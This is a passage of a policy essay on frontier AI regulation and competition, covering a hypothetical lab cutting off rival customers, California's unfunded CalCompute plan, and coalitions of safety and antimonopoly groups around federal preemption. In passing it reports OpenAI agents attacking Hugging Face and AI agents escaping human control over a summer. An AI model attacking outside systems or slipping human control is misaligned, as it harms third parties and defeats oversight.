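That arrangement lets the agencies exchange information quickly, but it also lets a president use an investigation to reward or punish a company. Anthropic told investors that it will probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny. There is no evidence that politics prompted the FTC's investigation, and the incidents that both companies disclosed are reason enough for one. Requiring the agencies to publish their advice to each other, with secrets removed, would make misuse easier to detect.

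### A laboratory asks to cut off its rivals

Suppose Congress has created a safety regulator. An incumbent sells access to its best model to 50 companies, six of which also develop competing models. The incumbent tells the regulator that some accounts are collecting thousands of answers on how to break into software. It asks for approval to cut off all six rivals and says security requires this.

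The regulator has a strong incentive to agree, because people will blame it if it refuses and an attack follows, but few will notice if a challenger goes bankrupt. If the regulator reports to the competition authority only once a year, as under Article 74(2), the authority might not learn of the decision until the challenger has run out of money.

Under a duty to consult, the competition authority has perhaps 15 working days to ask questions such as these:

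| Question | Answer that supports the security claim | Answer that suggests a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts look suspicious? | Mostly the rivals' | Mostly other customers' |
| Who keeps access? | Only customers with strong controls | A partner with weak controls that the incumbent partly owns |
| Has the incumbent tried anything narrower? | Yes, and identity checks and usage limits failed | No |
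| When did it first plan the cut-off? | After it found the suspicious accounts | Before, when a rival won a large contract |

Suppose the logs show four suspicious accounts, only one of which belongs to a rival. The incumbent's plan would leave the other three with access and cut off five rivals that had done nothing wrong. The regulator could instead suspend all four accounts for 30 days, then require identity checks, usage logs and limits on hacking questions for all 50 customers and the incumbent's own products. Any rival that met these conditions would keep its access.

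If the evidence instead shows that nobody can stop customers from extracting instructions for a biological weapon, the safety regulator should be able to end outside access, and the competition authority should accept that judgment, as *Meta* would suggest. The competition authority could still ask whether people can extract the same instructions from the incumbent's own public products, and propose a date for reviewing the ban.

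With joint guidance, the incumbent would have known beforehand that a ban aimed only at competitors would fail. A veto would let the competition authority stop such a ban, but it should not delay an emergency suspension, because a wrong veto could leave an attacker with access for weeks.

If the regulator approved the original plan without consulting anyone, the five rivals could sue. Without a savings clause, the incumbent would cite *Credit Suisse* and might win before trial. Even with one, the rivals would still have to overcome *Trinko*. Their best precedent is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a joint ticket with its smaller neighbour and could not give a good business reason. The incumbent also ended sales it had been willing to make, but it can offer a security reason. A written record of the consultation would help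 the court judge whether that reason was genuine.

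## Public computing capacity in safety laws

A challenger that loses access to an incumbent's model can train its own only if it can get enough chips. It will probably rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell AI. Public compute, meaning computing capacity that a government funds and allocates to researchers, small firms or public bodies, would give the challenger another supplier. Legislators also have reason to put public compute in a safety bill because independent researchers need chips to test models.

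California's SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing". The law's two stated aims are research that benefits the public and wider access to computing, and it does not mention testing.

### Testing models and training them

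Most safety tests are short jobs that need a few chips each. Researchers may remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so the machine must be well isolated. Training a competitive model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips, joined by a very fast network and reserved for one customer for months.

The table shows what 1,000 chips could do in a year, under the earlier assumptions about the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. Running continuously, they would provide 8.76 million chip-hours, which would cost about $17.5 million to rent. The first two job sizes are illustrative, and the third is the testing OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6.

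| Job | Chip-hours | Number in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Test an open-weight model on 8 chips for a week | 1,344 | About 6,500 |
| Fine-tune a model and test it again, on 64 chips for two weeks | 21,504 | About 400 |
| Automated attacks on a model's safeguards, at OpenAI's scale | 700,000 | 12 |
| Train a model with 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 1 |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | One every eight years |

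A cluster of this size would give testers ample capacity but would be nearly useless to a challenger at the frontier. With 30,000 chips, the state could give three challengers a year one training run of 10^26 operations each, but renting them would cost about $526 million a year. Testing and support for challengers also call for different ways of choosing users. A scientific panel can judge whether a test is worth running, but a body that allocates training runs is deciding which businesses to subsidise.

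Researchers cannot test a closed model with chips alone, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided the credits free, and the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages. The same money could run 1,000 chips in a public cluster for about eight days, but the cluster could not run GPT-5.6 Sol. With only that cluster, the investigators would have had to use an open-weight model or get public money to buy the credits. That money would still have gone to OpenAI, but the investigation would not have relied on a gift. A public compute programme for testers therefore needs a budget for paid access to closed models, and the researchers still need the legal protections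 described earlier.

### CalCompute from SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute first appeared in the vetoed SB 1047, and Senator Scott Wiener brought it back the next year in SB 53. Both bills called for a 14-member consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency to design a public computing system, but did not require anyone to build it.

The bills differ mainly in how officials choose the members. Under California's *SB 1047*, the agency's secretary would have chosen eight people from a list of eligible groups, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers would have chosen three each from the same list. SB 53 specifies which groups each official chooses from. The secretary appoints four representatives of universities and national laboratories and four technical experts, the Assembly Speaker appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints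 three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. SB 53 pays members only their expenses. Neither bill reserves a seat for a start-up or small developer, even though wider access to computing is one of the plan's two aims.

The enacted section, reproduced by CounselStack, requires a report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, a year later than SB 1047 would have. The report must cover:

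- the computing infrastructure California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money
- its governance, and a process for choosing users and projects
- the state's technology workforce, and the role of current public employees
- any proposed contracts or partnerships with companies and other outside bodies

The consortium dissolves once the agency submits the report, so the legislature would have to act again before anyone could buy a chip.

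The law requires the consortium to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The university has staff who run large computers, but neither bill stops a frontier laboratory or a chip company from donating. CalCompute must also include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", which limits how far the state can rely on rented machines. If a chip and its share of the building cost $40,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run, the state would pay $60,000 over four years, compared with about $70,000 to rent the chip continuously at $2 an hour. At those prices, owning is cheaper only if the chip is busy at least 86% of the time, and testers with irregular workloads might not use it that much.

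The CalCompute section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, and the bill is marked "Appropriation: NO". The bill's safety duties took effect in January 2026, but the CalCompute section did not.

### A consortium without an appropriation

California left CalCompute out of its budget in the May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). Business Standard's *California budget deal proposes new tax on digital software sales* reported that the final budget came to $351.7 billion and contained few major new spending commitments. Renting 1,000 chips would have taken about 0.005% of that budget, and paying the expenses of 14 volunteers far less, so cost alone does not explain the omission.

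An independent group that had been working with the agency then formed its own consortium. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to publish its report by January 1. But UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does*, a page on the group's website, had explained in May that the official consortium could not exist until the legislature provided funding. The report will therefore be a volunteer proposal with official encouragement, and nobody has a legal duty to submit or answer it.

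The group, which calls itself CalCompute, is working with very little money. In an online appeal, it asked donors for $3,700 for language models and $10,000 for computing. At $2 per chip per hour, $10,000 would rent one eight-chip server for 26 days. The group planned to finish its cost analysis in September, its governance proposals in October and the rest in December. In May, the UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research* still listed the cost and governance work as in progress. No draft of the framework appears to be public.

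CalCompute's prospects improved in November. On the 16th, the Government Operations Agency published safety recommendations from a panel that included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for licensed private regulators. StateScoop reports that the panel wants a publicly owned CalCompute so that independent researchers can test advanced systems and safety measures. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay auditors would fund it. During his campaign, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

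A surcharge would raise little. If six developers each paid an auditor $2 million a year, a 10% surcharge on those fees would bring in $1.2 million, enough to rent 68 chips all year. Renting 1,000 chips would take a surcharge of 146%. A surcharge would also discourage developers from hiring auditors as long as audits are voluntary in California. The panel recommends making independent testing compulsory. If that requirement applied only to large developers, they would pay for the cluster without any contribution from challengers.

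Public bodies in California are buying AI from incumbents and building some of their own. In June the state negotiated a half-price contract for its agencies to use Anthropic's Claude. Some colleges are setting up data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT (Echelman, 2026, *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers*). The University of California and the community colleges are discussing whether to expand such projects. California may therefore get some public compute through its universities before it funds CalCompute.

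### New York, Washington and Europe

Other governments have gone further, mostly through research programmes separate from any safety law. New York announced Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions, in 2024. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) the same year. The EU and its member states jointly fund AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with support staff for companies and researchers.

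| Programme | Chips | Budget | Who can use it | Access for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute | None | None | Undecided | An aim, with no share set |
| Empire AI | 96 in its first system; 288 newer ones announced in 2025 | More than $400 million, public and private | Researchers at member institutions | No direct share |
| NAIRR pilot | No cluster of its own; time on federal machines and company clouds | Agency funds and donations; a 2023 plan sought $2.6 billion over six years | US researchers and teachers | Some firms with federal research grants; no reserved share |
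| EU AI factories | Vary by site; about 24,000 in Germany's JUPITER | About €10 billion for supercomputers and AI factories, 2021–2027 | Researchers, public bodies and companies | Separate calls for industry; free for small firms' innovation projects |

Only the European programme has both large machines and a regular route for small companies to use them. JUPITER could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months if one user had the whole machine, but many users share it. Under the AI factories' mid-sized option, a company can receive up to 50,000 chip-hours, worth $100,000 at the earlier price. That yields about 7 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/1,400 of the American threshold. It could be enough for useful fine-tuning of an open-weight model but would make little difference to a frontier challenger.

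Empire AI's 384 chips would need about 20 years for such a run on the earlier assumptions, or perhaps half that because most of them are faster. The consortium's exemption from New York's RAISE Act therefore makes no practical difference for now.

### The argument for public ownership

Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, makes the antimonopoly case for CalCompute in a CalMatters guest commentary, *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025). She argues that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the computing that AI developers need, so companies without access to it cannot enter the market. She compares CalCompute to the Postal Service, a public option that would operate alongside private suppliers. Because it would have no profit motive, she argues, it would not have to put commercial interests ahead of its users'.

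Ganesh Sitaraman, the Vanderbilt law professor whose work Foster cites, developed the legal argument with Tejas Narechania of Berkeley. They describe AI as a series of connected markets, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and say a few firms control the first stages. They recommend public options together with rules that would separate some of these businesses or make suppliers serve all customers on equal terms. Sitaraman and Alex Pascal have also argued that the government needs its own AI capacity for national security to avoid depending on a few contractors.

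Public ownership helps most where a private supplier has a conflict of interest. A cloud company may own part of a laboratory whose model a researcher wants to criticise, or compete with the start-up that rents its chips. A public operator can promise the researcher and the start-up equal treatment. But a public option puts pressure on private prices only if many customers could switch to it, and 1,000 chips could serve very few. At that scale, a rule against discrimination by cloud companies would probably help challengers more and cost the state much less.

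Critics are partly right that the money would go to the companies whose power the programme is meant to reduce. A state that owns its cluster pays no margin to the big cloud companies but still has to buy chips, usually from Nvidia. Governments have some choice of supplier, since Finland's LUMI, one of Europe's largest machines, uses AMD chips. NAIRR has a more serious dependence, on donations. At its launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in contributions and Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits, and a programme that relies on such gifts has reason to avoid upsetting the donors.

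### Who gets the chips, and on what conditions

Political allocation is a realistic danger because free computing is valuable and officials have friends in universities and industry. SB 53 leaves the selection process to the consortium's report. Peer review would favour the best proposals but also well-known professors, and a queue would be fairer but could fill up with trivial projects. CalCompute could combine the two by giving small amounts to any qualified applicant in order of arrival and using expert review for large ones. A few further rules would protect both of its aims:

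- Reserve a fixed share of hours for independent safety testing.
- Exclude companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, counting affiliates so that an incumbent cannot apply through a subsidiary.
- Limit each user to 5% of the year's hours, with exceptions for urgent tests.
- Publish every award, along with the reviewers' financial ties to AI companies.

A public cluster of 1,000 chips would have a negligible effect on the frontier, though safety advocates might object that it speeds up the development they want to control. The greater risk is that it could help more people reproduce capabilities that only incumbents have today. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which 1,000 chips could perform in 81 days. Limiting each user to 5% of the cluster would allow them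 about 6 × 10^23 operations a year and delay the problem by roughly another year.

Such a model would fall below SB 53's compute threshold, but the state could set conditions on the use of its own computers without a new law. It could require dangerous-capability tests for any large training run and forbid the user to publish the weights until an independent reviewer had checked the results. Challengers would accept these conditions in return for free computing, which would cover the cost of meeting them.

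### Votes and promises

The voting record gives little evidence that public compute wins votes for safety duties. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before the July 2025 amendments added the duties on developers. That version dealt with CalCompute and whistleblowers, so the vote shows only that few politicians object to public computing in principle. SB 1047 also included CalCompute, and Newsom still vetoed it. Illinois passed its audit law almost unanimously in 2026, apparently without any public computing programme.

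When opponents bargained over SB 53 in September 2025, they concentrated on the bill's duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions, which included dropping the audits. The CalCompute clause stayed in the bill, and companies had no reason to fight it because it cost them nothing. It may have helped keep the bill's coalition together, since one of the bill's sponsors campaigns on economic power.

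Supporters also risk claiming success too early. After Newsom signed the law, the Economic Security Project announced that the law "creates CalCompute", a cluster for start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs. More than a year later, those groups still have no cluster to use.

Legislators had a procedural reason to leave the money out. California's constitution generally requires a two-thirds vote for spending from the state's general fund outside the budget, whereas SB 53 needed only a simple majority. A later bill could avoid this difficulty by starting small, with perhaps $1 million through the budget for the planning body and a year of testing, and postponing the decision on a large cluster until the cost report is finished. For $1 million, the state could rent about 57 chips for a year, enough to run more than 350 of the week-long tests in the table above.

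## What safety advocates and antimonopolists have backed together

SB 53 combined safety duties with a plan for public computing, and its sponsors included safety groups and a group that campaigns on economic power. Such alliances are easy to exaggerate because organisations can back the same cause with very different degrees of commitment. Groups that co-sponsor a bill in California usually help draft it, lobby for it and decide whether to keep supporting it when legislators amend it. Signing a joint letter commits groups to its wording but takes little effort. Separate calls for the same measure are the weakest evidence of an alliance, because the groups may have incompatible versions in mind.

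Which camp a group belongs to is also not always obvious. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) aims to steer powerful technologies away from "extreme large-scale risks", according to its press release by Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, which clearly makes it a safety group. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes itself more broadly, as a non-profit that advocates for the public interest on emerging technologies, in a press release by MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI Act Preemption Proposal*. Its campaigns for audits and binding standards put it with the safety groups. The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project exist to fight concentrated corporate power, and the AI Now Institute studies the power of the AI industry. Public Citizen, Demand Progress and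 the Tech Oversight Project fit neither camp neatly, although they often campaign against large technology companies.

### The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published when the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, shows that they supported it for quite different reasons. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wanted "workable solutions to mitigate the risk of critical harm", while Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action wanted to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power".

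The bill offered something to both safety advocates and antimonopolists. It would have required developers to test their most expensive models for the ability to cause critical harm. A version that Senator Scott Wiener's office summarised would also have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish transparent prices and avoid price discrimination, and would have created a council to promote safe open-source development. The pricing rule could have helped challengers directly, because a start-up that rents chips from a company with its own AI models would have been able to see whether it was paying more than other customers.

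Encode and Economic Security California Action returned as sponsors of SB 53, joined by Secure AI Project. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists neither the pricing rule nor the open-source council among the bill's provisions. Only CalCompute remained as direct help for challengers, and the legislature has not funded it. The safety groups also lost a good deal, as legislators dropped the audits and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An outside auditor or tester who reports a danger is therefore not covered. All three sponsors still backed the bill.

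SB 53 also had a long list of registered supporters, including FLI, Redwood Research, several labour organisations, Tech Oversight California and Anthropic. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments, so the list is better evidence of support for the bill in general than for its final text. Open Markets, the American Economic Liberties Project and AI Now are listed as neither supporters nor opponents. National organisations often take no formal position on state bills.

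### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4, 2026, after participants wrote it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Two of its 33 principles come from the antimonopoly tradition. Signatories agree under "No AI Monopolies" that monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation and endanger entrepreneurship must be avoided, and under "No Regulatory Capture" that AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them". The same signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They also want independent review of some highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them.

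The signatories include safety groups such as FLI, Encode, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Economic Security Project, the Tech Oversight Project, Public Citizen and Demand Progress's education fund also signed, as did trade unions and conservative and religious groups. Individual endorsers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The list of organisations published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) does not include Open Markets, the American Economic Liberties Project or AI Now.

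Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. They do not have to agree on when a large company becomes a monopoly, or on whether the remedy should be a merger ban, a break-up or a public competitor. The Project Liberty Institute wrote in a note attached to its signature that the mechanisms for keeping AI competitive "will need elaboration".

The principles on standards leave just as much undecided. Fathom, the organisation behind California's law on private verification bodies, signed a text that calls for "independent safety standards". Encode signed it too, and six months later asked for standards set by the government. The text's wording fits both positions, even though the two groups would write different laws.

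FLI's poll has a similar weakness. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 and found that 69% wanted to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly. Only 16% thought that concentration was natural and that policy should not punish size with antitrust or forced sharing. The first option combined two popular aims and included no drawbacks, so a voter who chose it might still oppose breaking up a company whose products they use every day.

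### The Great American AI Act

Preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than federal law, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. Technology companies have mostly sought a ceiling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Under an executive order that December, a Justice Department task force was to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" ones were to lose some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast.

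By May 2026 Representative Trahan was negotiating with Representative Jay Obernolte, the leading House Republican advocate of preempting state AI laws. A coalition including the American Economic Liberties Project, Encode and FLI urged her to leave the talks in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). The letter is the clearest case of an antimonopoly group and major safety groups signing the same statement. But nobody outside the talks had a bill to read, so the signatories were rejecting any deal that included preemption, whatever it offered in return.

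The deal appeared on June 4 as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was 269 pages long and had three sponsors from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) is the fullest assessment from the safety side. He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but says Congress should not pass it as written.

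Bullock mainly praises powers that states lack. The federal testing centre would have received $100 million a year, enough at the earlier rate for 250 specialists instead of 25. It could have licensed auditors, revoked their licences and set minimum requirements for audits. The Illinois law provides for none of these. The Commerce Department could have set a "minimum quality" for safety frameworks. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

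These duties would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft would therefore have spared most challengers, much as SB 53 does. Bullock also found gaps in it. The draft did not clearly require developers to fix safeguards that an auditor judged inadequate, and it would have protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law.

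In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

### What counts as development

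On June 18 more than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the draft, in a letter published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). Open Markets, the American Economic Liberties Project, AI Now and the economic-security groups all signed. They argue mainly that nobody can separate a model's behavior from its training. If a state forbids a model to help anyone build a biological weapon, the developer has to comply mostly through training, so its lawyers can argue that the rule regulates development. Companies would not need to win such cases, because a state attorney general with a small budget might give up rather than face years in court.

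Bullock reaches a similar conclusion from the case law. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban in effect gave slaughterhouses an order that federal law barred the state from giving. A court could treat a rule on AI deployment the same way if developers could obey it only by changing how they train their models. But the phrase "specifically regulating" is new to preemption law and narrower than others Congress has used, so he cannot say exactly which laws would be preempted. He is almost certain that California's law on training-data disclosure and Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child abuse material would be, but is unsure about state laws on children's use of chatbots.

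The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override SB 315, Illinois's audit law, but Bullock treats that law as one of the draft's obvious targets. Bullock's reading is more convincing, because an annual audit of how a developer manages risk covers decisions made before release. The disagreement supports the coalition's point that the clause would cause years of litigation.

Some of the letter's examples are weaker. It lists state laws that require a self-driving car to be able to obey traffic rules before it may operate. A judge could easily see those as rules about using a car on the road and leave them in place.

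### Why some safety groups did not sign in June

The Alliance for Secure AI signed the June letter, but FLI, Encode, Secure AI Project, ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not. This does not mean they supported the draft. MacKenzie reports that ARI and Encode, together with Public Citizen and Demand Progress, were collecting petitions in Massachusetts against the draft's preemption clause.

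The June signatories' wording may have put some of them off. They call the state-law ban the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping", though they also describe the provisions on audits as legitimate. For a group that mainly wants compulsory audits, those provisions are the reason to negotiate. Bullock estimates that an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support or tolerate a bill that replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk with a strong federal equivalent, though this is one lawyer's judgment and not a survey result. The June signatories ask for much more. They want Congress to leave state laws alone until it offers "far stronger protections" in every area it would take over.

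The difference is partly about time. Bullock worries that a lasting ceiling would block state laws that might pass between 2027 and 2029, when models could be far more dangerous. He also believes that only the federal government can regulate the most serious risks and that it needs years to build up the staff. A safety advocate who expects a crisis soon may reasonably give up some state authority so that the federal government starts hiring now, but an antimonopolist who expects the companies to capture a federal agency would be giving up the states that are still willing to act.

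### How the preemption clause changed

The federal proposal moved towards the coalition's position in less than six months:

| Date in 2026 | Text | What states could not do |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model, for three years |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Add substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
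| November 19 | Trahan's summary of a revised bill | Undercut the federal protections |

The July version was close to the narrow exchange that Bullock had said most safety advocates could accept. It would have left states free to regulate chatbots for children or discrimination in hiring, but frozen their rules on frontier safety just as those risks were growing. By the end of November, Trahan had released only a summary of that month's version, so nobody could yet test its wording the way Bullock had tested the June draft.

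The advocacy groups share the credit with elected officials. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, refused to support the June draft on the day it came out (*STATEMENT*, 2026). The Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter". MacKenzie reports that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the clause. In November the country's governors asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Democrats had also just won the House.

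The industry's main objection is that a federal floor would still leave companies with 50 sets of rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The June signatories answer that very few of the enacted laws regulate developers and that legislators deliberately made those few alike. The industry has a point about AI laws in general, but for frontier developers the coalition has the better case so far, since California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

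Lawmakers can limit duplication without capping state protections. SB 53 lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with federal rules at least as strict as its own. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, suggested at a December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts, according to Keith. EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

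SB 53's sponsors were more willing to accept a ceiling on local regulation when the state set it. The final law stops California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. That is easier to defend than a federal ceiling, because a city is unlikely to have the expertise to supervise a frontier laboratory. Their acceptance also suggests that they judge preemption partly by who gains power.

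### The September letter to the Senate

On September 16, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped human control, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. The signatories want Congress to:

- empower the government, instead of AI companies, to set binding and enforceable safety standards
- make independent audits of AI models compulsory
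- set a strong federal minimum and let states go further

These are more specific than the principles in the Declaration, and the signatories call them the minimum they expect of a federal law. All the safety groups that had stayed off the June letter signed, as did Economic Security Project Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Demand Progress Action and the Tech Oversight Project. If Bullock was right in July that most safety advocates would accept a narrow ceiling, they were asking for more by September. The incidents over the summer may have given them more leverage, or the advocates may have wanted a position their allies could share.

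The letter is mainly a safety document. The signatories warn of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and do not mention monopolies, market power or competition law. An antimonopolist can still support the demand for government-set standards, because these standards limit incumbents' influence. But none of the three demands would protect a challenger from high compliance costs or a slow regulator.

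Only eight of the 20 organisations had also signed in June. Counting affiliates, five groups appear on the Declaration and all three letters: the Economic Security Project, Demand Progress, Design It For Us, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. None of them works only on catastrophic risk. The alliance seems to depend heavily on groups that already campaign against several harms from technology companies.

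### Each group's record on the main proposals

The table treats affiliated organisations as one group. "Separately" means the group supported the measure on its own. "Milder text" means it signed the June letter, which praised federal standard-setting and rules for audits but did not demand that either be binding. A dash means only that the group did not sign or sponsor the texts described above, not that it is opposed or has no view.

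| Group | SB 53 | Preventing AI monopolies | Government-set standards | Compulsory audits | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Co-sponsored | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (May, September) |
| Secure AI Project | Co-sponsored | – | Signed | Signed | Signed (September) |
| FLI | Separately | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (May, September) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – (co-sponsored SB 1047) | – | Signed | Signed | Signed (September) |
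| ARI | – | – | Signed | Signed | Signed (September) |
| Alliance for Secure AI | – | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (June, September) |
| Economic Security Project | Co-sponsored | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (May, June, September) |
| Open Markets Institute | – | Separately | Milder text | Milder text | Signed (June) |
| American Economic Liberties Project | – | Separately | Milder text | Milder text | Signed (May, June) |
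| AI Now Institute | – | Separately | Milder text | Milder text | Signed (June) |
| Public Citizen | – | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (May, June, September) |
| Demand Progress | – | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (May, June, September) |
| Tech Oversight Project | Separately | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed (May, June, September) |

Every group has signed at least one letter supporting a federal floor, though no such letter was signed by all of them. None of these documents records a group opposing any of the five measures. The safety groups and the broader consumer groups solidly support binding standards and compulsory audits, but the three organisations that focus most on economic power have signed only the milder wording.

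### Antitrust waivers

The September letter went out four days after Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver but took no position on one. It says that companies' voluntary promises fall short without binding federal standards, which is an argument for legislation but does not rule out a waiver. The Declaration's signatories had agreed in March that AI companies should not be "exempted from regulatory oversight". An opponent of waivers could quote that principle, but FLI published it six months before the dispute, and a waiver with close official supervision might satisfy it.

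Safety advocates and antimonopolists are likely to disagree because they see different dangers in competition between laboratories. An agreement to slow down could save lives if the main danger is that companies release models too early. If the main danger is that a few companies control an essential technology, the same agreement gives them practice in acting together. The Great American AI Act would have renewed the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The June signatories did not discuss that clause, so their letter is poor evidence that antimonopolists accept even narrow exemptions.

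### Licensing and catastrophic risk

The Declaration goes further on licensing than any American frontier AI law. Its signatories want an independent body with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override" highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable, and they want it to review those systems before development begins. By signing, the Economic Security Project accepted this review in principle, along with the opposition to monopolies. It did not agree to any particular deadline, fee or right of appeal, and those terms would determine whether the review shut challengers out.

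The coalition behind SB 1047 avoided the question of whether developers should need government approval to release a model. The California Assembly's analysis includes an assurance that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". The September signatories asked for more examination of models before release, including release to a company's own staff, but did not say whether the government should be able to refuse permission. The Great American AI Act would have licensed auditors but not models. A group can therefore support compulsory audits without having decided whether it wants government approval of releases.

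Groups that give different weight to catastrophic risk would accept different bargains. The June signatories write at length about children, fake sexual images, biased hiring and medical decisions, and mention weapons and cyberattacks more briefly. The September signatories put catastrophe first. Several groups signed both, so the two concerns are compatible. But if Congress offered strict audits for frontier models in return for a three-year freeze on state deepfake laws, a group that expects AI to threaten millions of lives might accept, while one that works with victims of deepfakes would see no reason to. Bullock, who puts catastrophic risk first, would also reject that bargain, because he thinks it makes little political sense to override popular child-safety laws in a bill that offers children nothing.

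### Open-weight models and breaking up firms

Neither the Declaration nor the letters take a clear position on open-weight models. One of the Declaration's principles requires powerful systems to have a mechanism that lets "human operators" shut them down promptly. Someone who runs a downloaded model can shut down their own copy, but the developer cannot shut down copies that other people run. A safety advocate could therefore read the principle as a restriction on publishing weights, while an antimonopolist could read it as a rule for whoever runs the model, which would allow open weights to remain a source of competition.

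The same conflict arose over SB 1047, even though the bill would have created an open-source council. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* warned that the bill would limit access to future open models and so harm safety research that depends on them. According to the Assembly's analysis, downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". R Street is a free-market think tank, so its letter does not show that antimonopoly groups opposed the bill, only that open weights have support from people who disagree on most other questions of competition policy.

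Safety advocates and antimonopolists disagree less about break-ups that separate different businesses. Suppose a company owns both a cloud service and a frontier laboratory. Making it sell one of them would leave the same number of frontier laboratories and might give challengers a supplier that does not compete with them. Splitting the laboratory into two rivals would increase competition more directly, but both successors would probably need copies of the best model. Regulators would then have two sets of weights to protect from theft and two companies under pressure to release the next model first. Many safety advocates could support the sale of the cloud service but oppose splitting the laboratory, and the Declaration does not specify which of these "No AI Monopolies" requires.

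### From principles to bill text

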